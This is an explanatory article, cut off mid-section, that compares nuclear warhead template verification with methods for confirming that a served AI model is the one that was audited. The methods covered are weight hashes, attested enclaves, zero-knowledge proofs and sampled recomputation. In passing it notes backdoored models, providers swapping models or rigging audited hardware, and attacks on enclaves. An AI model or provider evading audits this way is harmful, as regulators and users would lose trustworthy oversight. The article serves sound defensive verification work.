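# Confirming that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited: the warhead template comparison

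## How warhead templates work, and the AI audit question that resembles them

In an AI audit, people outside the company that makes a model test it and record what they find. The public then uses copies of a model that run on the company's computers, which outsiders cannot inspect. Even a very good audit does not show whether those copies are of the model the auditors tested.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. A country presents a closed container and declares that it holds a nuclear warhead. Foreign inspectors have to decide whether the declaration is true without learning the warhead's design, which the country keeps secret. One solution, called the template approach, is to measure a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine and compare every later container with the stored result. This approach is a useful comparison for AI audits because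 its procedures specify exact numbers and people have thought hard about how to cheat it.

### Why a treaty would need to recognize a warhead

Treaties between the United States and Russia have so far avoided the need to confirm that an object is a warhead. Inspectors check delivery vehicles (missiles, submarines and bombers) and count warheads indirectly through the vehicles that carry them (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). A missile silo, for example, is large and does not move, and the treaty assigns it an agreed number of warheads.

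This works while a treaty limits only the weapons on such vehicles. A treaty on whole arsenals would also cover short-range weapons and warheads in storage, which inspectors can't find by looking for silos. They would have to examine warheads one at a time, in storage and on the way to dismantlement, and decide whether each container holds a real warhead.

The country that owns the warheads, called the host in the literature, has a reason to cheat, because it could hand over convincing fakes for dismantlement, take the treaty credit and keep the real weapons. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, sort such fakes into two kinds. In an isotopic hoax, the host replaces a valuable component with a cheaper one of similar shape, for example weapons-grade plutonium with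 reactor-grade plutonium. The two grades contain different mixes of isotopes, which are variants of the same element that differ in mass. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in the right amounts but in a useless arrangement, such as rough slabs of plutonium where a weapon needs precisely engineered shells.

An honest host also has a good reason to limit what inspectors learn, because anyone who knows the design can spread it or study the weak points of the weapons that stay in service. But a measurement detailed enough to detect a fake also seems detailed enough to reveal the design. Most research on warhead verification is aimed at solving this problem.

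### Attributes and templates

Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews two approaches that American and Russian weapons laboratories developed, partly together.

With the attribute approach, the parties agree on a list of properties that a warhead should have, usually starting with the presence of plutonium, and then check whether the object in the container has them. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russian scientists designed such a system with help from two American laboratories. It checked that plutonium was present, that there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, a sign of weapons material. An "information barrier", a layer of electronics or software around the detector, processes the classified readings and shows the inspectors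 only pass or fail.

An object can satisfy a list of attributes without being a warhead. A three-kilogram brick of suitable plutonium would pass all three tests. Designers have added more attributes, such as symmetry or the presence of explosives, but Vavrek and colleagues point out that no one can be sure the list is long enough. A list may also reveal sensitive information if its attributes describe real warheads closely.

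The template approach does without the list. The inspectors accept one object as genuine, called the reference item (arms controllers also say "golden warhead"). The parties measure it and store the resulting signature, called the template. Each object checked later, called the test item, has to give the same signature. Some authors, including Vavrek and colleagues, use "template" for the reference warhead itself. Nobody has to interpret the signature or say how much plutonium it implies, because the check is only whether the signatures match.

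Most template systems record gamma rays, the radiation that plutonium and uranium emit as they decay. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the surrounding material absorbs some of them. So the spectrum, a count of the rays that arrive at each energy, depends on both what is in the container and how it is arranged. Uranium-235 is hard to detect this way because its gamma rays are weak and easy to shield. For weapons that use it, designers propose active systems, which use an outside radiation source to provoke a response. Yan and Glaser report that one of these, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, correctly told 16 types of weapons and components apart in a blind experiment.

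A template can identify a warhead's type. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, summarizes trials of three detection technologies at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The signatures of different weapon types were clearly distinguishable, but recognizing one individual weapon among others of its type was very difficult. A match therefore supports the claim "this is a warhead of model 1" but gives little support to "this is the very warhead we saw last year". The first claim is mostly what inspectors need for a treaty that counts warheads by type.

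Yan and Glaser describe a broad consensus that templates suit a regime with many items of the same type, and that they are harder to cheat than attributes. With attributes, however, inspectors can test the equipment on an unclassified standard object, and nobody has to store secret data between visits. A template is probably classified, so somebody has to guard it for years, and the host and the inspectors each have to be sure the other has not tampered with it. In the 1990s, unresolved concerns about this sensitive data helped push American and Russian research from templates toward attributes.

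### A secret card with a public fingerprint

Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, address this problem of keeping a template secret while proving that nobody has altered it. They start from an American system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), whose predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in their containers at Pantex since 1994. TRIS needs only 16 numbers per template, but it stores them electronically, and Glaser and colleagues note that nobody has yet convincingly shown inspectors that such a system's hardware and software do what the host claims. They therefore make everything as simple as possible, putting the template on a punched card and running the measurement with a vintage 6502 processor.

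The host, working alone, first measures the gamma spectrum of one of its own warheads of the relevant type. The system sorts the gamma rays by energy into 12 bins, each 250 kiloelectronvolts (a unit of energy) wide, covering the range from 0 to 3,000. It stops after exactly 262,144 counts, which is 2 to the power of 18. Plutonium objects of the sort the team measured give about 2,000 counts a second, so a measurement takes two to three minutes. The template is the resulting set of 12 whole numbers, one count for each bin.

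The host then punches them into a card with room for 512 bits. Each bin gets 24 bits, for a total of 288. Another 16 bits hold a checksum, a number used to catch reading errors. The remaining 208 bits are padding, arbitrary digits that the host chooses and that are unrelated to the warhead.

The padding is needed because the next step uses a cryptographic hash. A hash function is a public recipe that turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and even the smallest change in the data gives a completely different string. Glaser and colleagues use SHA3-512, which always produces 512 bits, printed as 128 characters. For a hash function to be useful in security, it must be practically impossible to work back from the hash to the data, to find other data with the same hash as a given piece, or to find any two pieces of data that share a hash. The inspectors can therefore record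 the hash of the card and keep it without learning the template, and the hash will be different if the host changes the card.

Without padding, an inspector could work out the 12 numbers by hashing plausible sets until a result matched, since anyone can compute a hash. The padding adds 208 unknown bits to the card, which makes that search infeasible.

When the inspectors arrive, the machine reads the card and displays its hash before measuring anything, which commits the host to the template. The inspectors record the hash. The protocol then lets them choose a warhead that they have grounds to trust, perhaps straight from the front section of a ballistic missile. The machine measures this warhead, compares the 12 new counts with the 12 on the card, and shows pass or fail. After a pass, both sides accept the card and its hash for all future inspections. If the host had secretly made the card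 from a fake, it would fail this test unless the inspectors picked a fake of the same kind or the host had rigged the machine.

The comparison has to allow for chance, because radioactive decay is random and the same object never gives quite the same counts twice. Glaser and colleagues use a standard statistical measure, chi-squared. Write T for the template's count in a bin and N for the new count in that bin. Then

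χ² = Σ (N − T)² / T, summed over the 12 bins.

Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in some bin. Chance alone will typically move a new measurement by about 100, and a difference of 100 adds 100² / 10,000 = 1 to the sum. A difference of 400 adds 16, so two bins that far out push the sum past 30, the team's threshold. Since the total number of counts is fixed, only 11 of the 12 bins can vary freely, so a genuine item should score about 11 on average. It will score above 30 roughly once in 1,000 measurements, which means the false alarm rate, or how often an honest party fails the check by chance, is about 0.1%.

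In each later inspection, the host supplies the card, the machine displays the hash, and the inspectors check it against the one in their records. The machine then measures the candidate and shows pass or fail.

The team tested this on a solid 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, and every chi-squared value in 100 repeated measurements stayed well below 30. This is good evidence that the instrument is stable, but much weaker evidence about a real inspection, because the template and all the measurements came from the same ball and the trial included no fake. As Glaser and colleagues note, warheads of one type differ slightly in age, composition and manufacture, which would spread the scores more widely. The parties would have to negotiate the threshold, and they could agree on rules for repeat tests to reduce false alarms. The team also accepts that someone may be able to defeat passive measurements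 of this kind, and sees the method as a first layer, followed by more involved measurements on a random selection of items.

The parties can lay a mask with cutouts over a card so that the inspectors see only some of its holes, which is not possible with an encrypted file. One mask would show that bins 5 to 8 each hold fewer than 8,192 counts, which reveals a little about the object without giving away its spectrum. Another would uncover all of bin 11, where most of the counts come from a small thorium source built into the detector, whose strength both parties know. If the number there looks wrong, the host may have hidden a radiation source nearby to upset the calibration.

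### What any such protocol has to achieve

According to Vavrek and colleagues, an ideal protocol must clear all real warheads, raise an alarm on all hoaxes and, when the host is honest, reveal nothing beyond the verdict. Cryptographers call this last requirement the zero-knowledge property. Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, after several decades of research, no technology had met all three requirements at once. The two experiments they discuss at most length show how meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet another.

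Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) focused on secrecy in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They shoot neutrons through an object onto detectors that form a visible bubble for each neutron they record. Beforehand, the host privately loads the detectors with the "complement" of the reference warhead's image, so that a genuine item brings every detector up to the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector then sees a flat pattern and learns nothing from it. The inspector also decides at random which detector set goes with which item, to stop the host from pairing a doctored set with a fake.

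Their example assumes that one of ten items is the reference and that a fake has a 10% chance of passing when paired with the wrong detector set. The host's best way to cheat is to present nine fakes with nine matching detector sets. This works if the one honest set happens to be paired with the reference, a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which still passes 10% of the time. A cheating host therefore escapes a single round at most 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19). A real protocol cannot guarantee an alarm on every hoax, but the parties can make a miss less likely by repeating rounds, which takes more work.

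The trial used patterns of aluminum and steel cubes. Vavrek and colleagues object that fast neutrons are barely sensitive to which isotopes an object contains, so a well-chosen substitute material could pass, although they note proposals to add further neutron energies. They instead sent high-energy photons through mock warheads made of depleted uranium plates between slabs of plastic, and through hoaxes with lead in place of the uranium. Uranium-238 absorbs photons at particular energies, and a foil of secret composition behind the object scrambles the signal before it reaches the detectors. The team could tell uranium from lead with high confidence. They concede that the method is not zero-knowledge, because inspectors would see the scrambled spectra as well as the pass-or-fail result.

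Vavrek and colleagues follow cryptographers in using "completeness" for the requirement that genuine items always pass. Here, that requirement is called "no false alarms", and "completeness" means that every item that should be checked is within reach of the check. An inspection can have no false alarms and still be incomplete. If a host with 1,000 warheads brings 900 to inspection, all 900 may pass while the other 100 sit in a bunker the inspectors don't know about.

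### The same question about an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output. Using the finished model is called inference. A computer does a long series of calculations with a user's request and the weights to produce an answer.

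The provider is the company that runs the model for others. Its customers normally do not have the weights. They send requests to a data center, where many copies of the model run at once with other software and settings. These include settings that affect how the model words its answers, standing instructions that users do not see, and filters that block certain requests or replies. The served model is the combination of weights, software and settings that produces the answers users receive.

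An auditor is an outside party that examines a model, for instance for dangerous abilities, bias or safeguards that fail. Auditors face a problem close to the inspector's, because a provider has its own reasons not to hand everything over. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copy problem", in which whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually nothing technical stops them from passing it on. This is a serious worry for a company whose main asset is a file. The paper also describes an "edit problem", in which whoever stores information can alter it before sending it, and the recipient has no way of knowing.

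The edit problem raises a question of identity once a model is deployed in a product. Bluemke and colleagues write that people who rely on a model's predictions might ask whether these "are actually coming from the original audited model". They propose a trusted public registry of models and audits, along with cryptographic evidence that ties a prediction to an entry in the registry. Their paper surveys tools that might do this but does not build such a system.

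The deployed model can differ from the audited one without anyone being dishonest. Providers fix faults, release a new version under an old name, or change the software to make answers cheaper, and any of these can leave users with something the auditors never saw. A dishonest provider could show the auditors a cautious model and serve the public a different one. The two cases may look alike from the outside for quite a while.

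Legislators have started to make audits compulsory. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From January 1, 2028, any such developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state with a requirement of this kind. The requirement may not last in its present form. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new third-party auditing duties on AI developers, though one of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

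The Illinois auditors must check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the published documents that set out how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. They get access to all the materials they reasonably need, and they must assess the company's internal controls. The law lists what the audit report must contain, but the list does not include a finding that the public is using the model the company assessed. A thorough auditor could check this as part of assessing internal controls, but the law does not require it or specify a method.

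The table pairs the parts of a warhead inspection with their closest counterparts in an AI audit.

| Role | Warhead inspection | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Party that owns the object | Host | Provider |
| Party that checks it | Inspector | Auditor |
| Reference item | Warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine | Audited model |
| Test item | Candidate warhead in its container | Served model |
| Secret to protect | Warhead design | Weights, and often the users' data |
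| Template | Twelve gamma-ray counts on a punched card | Hash of the weight files, or a statistical profile of the model's answers |
| Rule for a match | Chi-squared below an agreed threshold | Identical hashes, or a difference within an agreed margin |
| Way to check without seeing the secret | Information barrier that shows only pass or fail | Protected hardware, or a trusted third party's computer |
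| Fake | Isotopic or geometric hoax | Any other model in place of the audited one |

Inspectors can't hash a warhead, so they have to measure it, accept noise in the results and argue about thresholds. In the card protocol, the hash protects only the 12 numbers that came out of the measurement. Model weights are already digital, so a provider can hash every bit of them.

The harder problems with warhead templates also apply to AI audits, largely unchanged. One is initialization, which means establishing that the reference item is what it is claimed to be before any comparison begins. Yan and Glaser call this the most fundamental challenge of the template approach, and Vavrek and colleagues do not resolve it. For AI, the question is whether the model the auditors received was the provider's real product or something the provider had prepared for them.

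Substitution is the equivalent of presenting a hoax warhead. After the audit, the provider serves a different model from the one the auditors accepted. The question is whether the check would detect this, even if the two models are nearly identical or the provider uses the other model for only some answers.

Another question is completeness, meaning whether the check covers every copy of the model or only those the provider has listed. A warhead inspector deals with a limited number of heavy objects, but a provider can duplicate a model in the time it takes to copy a file, run the copy in a different building or country, and delete it when demand falls.

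## The case for weight hashes and attested hardware

An AI auditor can compare weight hashes instead of measurements, and so can require an exact match, with no threshold to negotiate and no false alarms from chance. Supporters of this approach argue that auditors should not accept an approximate match when they can get an exact one. But a hash only identifies a file and does not show which file produced a given answer, which is what the auditor wants to know.

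According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on how outsiders can check AI development, showing which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Developers also have a commercial reason to do this, because they can use the same evidence to detect tampering by their own staff.

### Hashing hundreds of gigabytes

If a program hashes a 140-gigabyte file from start to finish, checking one small part later means hashing the whole file again. The hosting company Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, describes how it avoids this with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes. Its tool cuts the file into 4-kilobyte blocks, about 34 million for a model this size, and hashes each block to 32 bytes. It then hashes these hashes in groups of 128, which leaves about 267,000, and repeats the step to get about 2,100, then 17, and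 finally a single root hash that depends on every bit of the file.

To check a single block, a computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, then hashes the group that contains the stored hash, and so on up to the root. For the 140-gigabyte model this takes five hash calculations. To hide a change to a block, somebody would have to change every hash above it, including the root, which the checker already holds. The stored hashes make the file about 0.8% larger. Tinfoil needed about four minutes to package and hash a 183-gigabyte model and 13 and a half minutes for a 554-gigabyte one, and it has to do this only once per model.

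The hash covers the file layout as well as the weights, so two people who download the same model but arrange the files differently will get different root hashes. Tinfoil's tool avoids this by fixing the layout and starting from one exact published version. A mismatch shows only that something differs, which could be a harmless setting or an entirely different model.

Anyone can recompute the root hash of a model whose weights are public. When the weights are secret, outsiders can't do this, but an auditor can record the root hash during the audit and compare it with the one in use afterwards. The inspectors in the punched-card protocol did the same with the hash of the host's card.

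### What a signature adds

A root hash does not show who made the file, but the developer can add this information by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the digital signature with the matching public key.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers sign statements about a model's training data, the software that built it and the results of security scans, as well as its hash. Each statement includes the hash of the exact file it describes, so nobody can reuse a favorable statement for another file with the same name. Before a company lets a model into its systems, a verification step checks the statements and allows, quarantines or blocks the file.

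Tan and colleagues also state the limit of such checks. A model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, even if its file is intact and correctly signed. The signature shows that the developer vouched for those exact bytes, but an audit is still needed to test how the model behaves.

An intact, signed file may also have nothing to do with the answers users receive. A provider could hash the audited file for every visitor but load a different file to serve the public. Even if the provider is honest, someone who controls the host machine can change the disk after the signature check and before the model loads, which is why Tinfoil decided against relying on signatures alone. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the computer running the model.

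### From a file to a running model

Attested inference supplies that evidence with special hardware. The model runs in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected area of a processor that keeps even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certificates that let outsiders confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. The rest of the scheme depends on that key staying inside the chip.

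When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, including the operating system and its startup settings. The resulting hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone changes the software.

This alone does not identify the model, because the weights are so large that the server loads them from disk after the enclave has started and the hardware has finished measuring. Tinfoil therefore writes the root hash of the weights into the startup settings, which the measurement covers. As the server reads each block from disk, an operating system component called dm-verity checks it against the root hash. If a block does not match, the read fails and the data never reaches the program that runs the model. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013. So although the measurement happens before the weights load, it shows that the computer can only load weights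 with the right hash.

Tinfoil reports that these checks make loading about 80% slower on a fast drive when none of the file is already in memory. Such a load normally happens once per server start. The model then runs at full speed because the checking component is no longer used. From that point, the weights are safe from tampering only as long as the enclave keeps outsiders away from the memory.

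To see the measurement, the user's or auditor's software sends the processor a nonce, a random number that has not been used before. The processor puts the nonce and the measurement into a statement and signs it with the hardware key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient: the signature has to trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement has to match a version the recipient trusts, and the nonce has to be the one just sent. Without the nonce, a provider could record a genuine statement on the day of the audit and replay it for years.

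A provider could show a genuine statement from one machine and send the user's request to another. To prevent this, the enclave creates an encryption key and includes it in the evidence, and the user's software encrypts the request so that only that enclave can read it. The AI company Cohere offers encrypted hosting, and its customer guide, *Verifying Your Deployment*, describes software on the customer's side that makes these checks on every session and blocks the connection if any of them fails. The software checks evidence from the graphics chips (GPUs) as well as the main processor, since large models do most of their calculations on GPUs. Cohere's app displays a green shield beside each protected model, but the guide warns customers not to rely on it because the display isn't tied to their own connection.

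Cohere's guide lists many measured components, including the firmware, the operating system and the rules for which programs may run, but it does not name a hash of the model weights. An auditor should therefore ask what a measurement covers. An audit of a model needs evidence that the approved software is running with the exact weights that were audited, not only that it is running on a genuine chip.

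The auditor also has to know what the measured software does. A program could load the audited weights, pass every check and still forward some requests to another model. Someone has to read the code, build it independently and confirm that the build's measurement matches that of the deployed software. If the provider publishes the code and the build instructions, any outsider can do this, and nobody has to repeat it until the software changes.

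### Carrying an audit result through to an answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to cover the audit as well as the later answers. It is designed for a provider and an auditor that don't trust each other. The provider won't share the weights, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the provider could then prepare the model for them. So both check the signed statement from an enclave that neither controls, then send it their secrets in encrypted form.

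The protocol has three stages. The first is optional and deals with quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so the model takes less memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. The provider sends the original model to an enclave, which produces the quantized copy, hashes both versions and signs a statement linking the two hashes. The statement goes into a public log.

In the second stage, the audit, a fresh enclave receives the quantized copy from the provider, and the test program and questions from the auditor. It runs the tests in isolation, so malicious code in either party's files cannot affect the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall result. A second signed statement links the hashes of the model, test program and questions to the result.

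In the third stage, an enclave that serves users fetches the earlier statements from the log. The provider loads its model, and the enclave shuts the process down if the model's hash does not match the one in the statements. A user sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a third signed statement, which links the model, question, answer and audit result. The user can keep this statement and show it to a regulator. The chain also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

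The protocol's one weakness is that it lets a provider audit the quantized copy and then serve the original, on the grounds that one approximates the other. The hashes prove how the two models are related, but not that they behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype with Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment on Amazon's cloud service, and a version of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits each. They ran 500 questions from each of three tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the model in the enclave scored 51.4%. The same quantized model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two ordinary processor setups without an enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute differences of this size to randomness in the answers. An unquantized version on a GPU scored 58.9%. The enclave therefore had little effect on the score, but shrinking the model to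 fit inside it lowered the score by several points.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), against 202 on the GPU, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes instead of a second and a half. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Moving from a GPU to an ordinary processor multiplied the cost by 21.7, the paper's headline figure, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but had not built that version. Their results are good evidence that the chain of statements works, but only weak evidence of what it would cost a large provider.

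### The provider has the machines in its own building

Glaser and colleagues built their warhead-measuring machine around a vintage processor so that both sides could trust it. A modern AI chip is far too complicated to trust in the same way, and it may spend its whole working life in the provider's data center with no auditor watching. Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, and a provider that extracted the signing key from a genuine chip could sign statements about software that never ran.

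Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the declared scope of protection for its widely used H100 chip, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article from the Italian technology site noze. That is a fair warning to customers who want to keep data safe from remote hackers and careless cloud staff. But it does not help much with an audit, where the person with access to the machine may be the one who wants to cheat.

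Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption keeps someone with physical access from reading data in use. They also note that the measurement covers the firmware, so users can reject versions with known faults. This protects users only if their software rejects those versions. Cohere requires a minimum firmware version on AMD processors, but on Intel processors it treats outdated firmware as a warning that customers should review.

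Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running every step on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can later choose which signature to believe. A cheating provider would then have to break every enclave that anyone relies on. But the weights and test questions would sit in all of the enclaves, and a fault in any one could leak them.

Another answer is to enclose the hardware. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside a case that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and fit it to existing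 chips. Like the seals on a warhead container, such a case would give inspectors something to examine.

How much the objection matters depends on who is cheating. A provider that rents its machines from a cloud company cannot open them without that company's help. A provider with its own data centers can open its machines, but it would risk a great deal to hide a cheaper model, and some of its staff would know. A government that wanted to deceive another government would have the laboratories and the motive, and could keep its staff quiet. The AViD summary concludes that signed statements from inside a hostile state's data center are unlikely to be enough on their own, and recommends adding outside measurements such as power use.

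Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in a report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025. They proposed running the same code and weights in enclaves during both evaluation and deployment to confirm that the evaluated model is the one in use. They predicted that minimal versions "will likely be available soon" but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

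The first half of that prediction has held up well. Schnabl and colleagues published their prototype in 2025, and by early 2026 Tinfoil was running a commercial service that ties weights to signed measurements. Bicakci also describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the model's standing instructions. The doubt about states remains. According to the AViD summary, current enclaves are also generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

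### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. It lets a provider prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Here the provider would prove that it has weights with a particular hash and that running them on a particular question gives a particular answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the case for preferring such proofs to every other method, because they depend only on cryptographic assumptions and anyone can check them at any later time without having the weights.

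South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how an audit could use zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs the model on a set of test questions and publishes the score with proofs that every answer came from weights with one particular hash. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. The provider can answer users immediately and generate proofs afterwards, or only when someone asks. South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models, including image classifiers and a small text generator. Their proofs keep the weights secret but reveal the model's general architecture.

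In Solberg's proof system, for example, the provider acts as the prover and records the intermediate values of the whole calculation. Together with the weights, these come to about 117 billion numbers for a question and answer of 4,096 tokens. The provider lengthens this record with an error-correcting code, so that the encoded versions of any two different records differ in at least half of their positions. It then commits to the encoded record with a Merkle tree, much as Tinfoil commits to a set of weights.

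Checking every step of the calculation would take the verifier longer than running the model, so a standard technique called sumcheck combines billions of equations into a few that the verifier tests at random points. If any equation is false, the combined test almost certainly fails. The random points come from a hash of everything the prover has already committed to, so the prover can't choose convenient ones. The verifier also checks random positions in the coded record. The code spreads each value across the whole record, so the prover can't confine a false value to a few positions. Solberg calculates that a false claim would pass the interactive form of the test with a probability of about 1 in 2^103.

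The time needed to make these proofs has fallen quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, where an older system needed 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. Qu, Sun and colleagues, who worry that providers may quietly serve smaller models to save money, cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds in *zkGPT*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) makes proofs for a tiny model on a laptop. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an independent researcher's preprint, aims to prove answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software.

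| System | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* (2025) | 117 million | 599 seconds |
| Qu and colleagues (2025) | 117 million | About 22 seconds |
| *Jolt Atlas* (2026) | 0.25 million | 14 seconds on a laptop |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Song (2026) | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds |
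| Solberg (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, according to Solberg (2026) | 401 billion, of which 16 billion work on any one token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

These figures come from different machines and text lengths, so they are not a fair basis for ranking the systems, but they do show that expectations are out of date. In April 2026, Bicakci wrote that the cost was still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. In November, Solberg published a proof for a model of that size that costs about 6 cents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, called such systems early-stage infrastructure that could not simply replace ordinary serving. That still seems right, because Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, and about 90 times as long as producing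 it with fast commercial-style software.

These proofs cover only a converted version of the model. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal numbers, and the results can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them. A proof needs an exactly defined calculation, so Solberg converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. The converted and original models agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, the converted model scores 81.8% and the original 83.2%. An auditor who wants to rely on such proofs should therefore audit the converted model.

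Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct a secret model. The proofs are large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take about 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. Solberg presents the system as a tool for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, does hide the weights, and Solberg puts its proofs at about 19 megabytes per request. The AViD summary recorded in May 2026 that Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype of provable inference, and Anthropic released FlashProve within six months. The tests Solberg reports used Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights, so they don't show that users of Anthropic's own models can get proofs. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the most likely one after a passage of 1,024 tokens.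 Unlike Solberg's system, it does not check the random choices that make a chatbot's answers vary.

Proofs take so much computing that providers are unlikely to prove every answer. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared full proofs with enclaves and with lighter checks on samples in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. They concluded that full proofs suit audits on demand, where secrecy and certainty about particular answers justify the extra computing. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as an answer, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 5% to the provider's computing bill. Each proof confirms which model produced that answer alone, so it doesn't rule out the provider switching models between checks.

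### What the auditor learns

The schemes support different claims, and each leaves the auditor with something to take on trust.

| Scheme | What the auditor learns | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | The provider has a file identical to the audited one | That the provider uses this file to answer users |
| Signed hash | The developer also vouched for that exact file | That the developer has kept its signing key secret |
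| Attested inference with a hash of the weights | A known program, able to load only those weights, was running when the auditor sent the challenge | The chip maker, the physical security of the chip, and the auditor's own reading of the program |
| Attestable Audits | A particular model got a particular test result, and a particular answer came from a model linked to it | The same as for attested inference, in every enclave along the chain |
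| Proof of inference | A particular answer follows from weights with a particular hash | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |

None of these methods requires the provider to hand over its weights, although Solberg's proofs would leak them over time. They also don't show that the model is safe, fair or accurate, as Bicakci notes about attestation.

The schemes also differ in how much of the product they cover. A provider may add hidden instructions to a user's request or filter the model's answer. Enclave software can include the instructions and the filter, so the measurement can cover them along with the weights. A proof of inference covers only the calculation that turns the model's input into its output, unless the provider builds the other steps into the claim. If the auditors tested a chatbot with its filters switched on, even a perfect proof about the weights would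 not show whether users get the same filters.

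## The case for recomputing a random sample of answers

A proof of inference takes tens of times as much computing as producing the answer, and attested hardware requires the auditor to trust a chip in the provider's building. An auditor who can run the model avoids both problems by recomputing answers. The provider records each request and its answer. The auditor picks some records at random, runs the requests on a trusted copy of the audited model and compares the answers.

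Recomputing a random sample lets the provider serve users on ordinary chips at full speed, because the checking happens later on another machine. The auditor checks real answers instead of special test questions, so a provider gains nothing by learning to recognize a test. The comparison can also catch accidental faults early, which gives the provider its own reason to want it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers.

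A weight hash can confirm that the trusted copy is the audited model. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same answer.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness so that answers vary. An auditor who knows the seed, the starting value the computer uses to produce its random numbers, can repeat the draw because the same seed always gives the same numbers.

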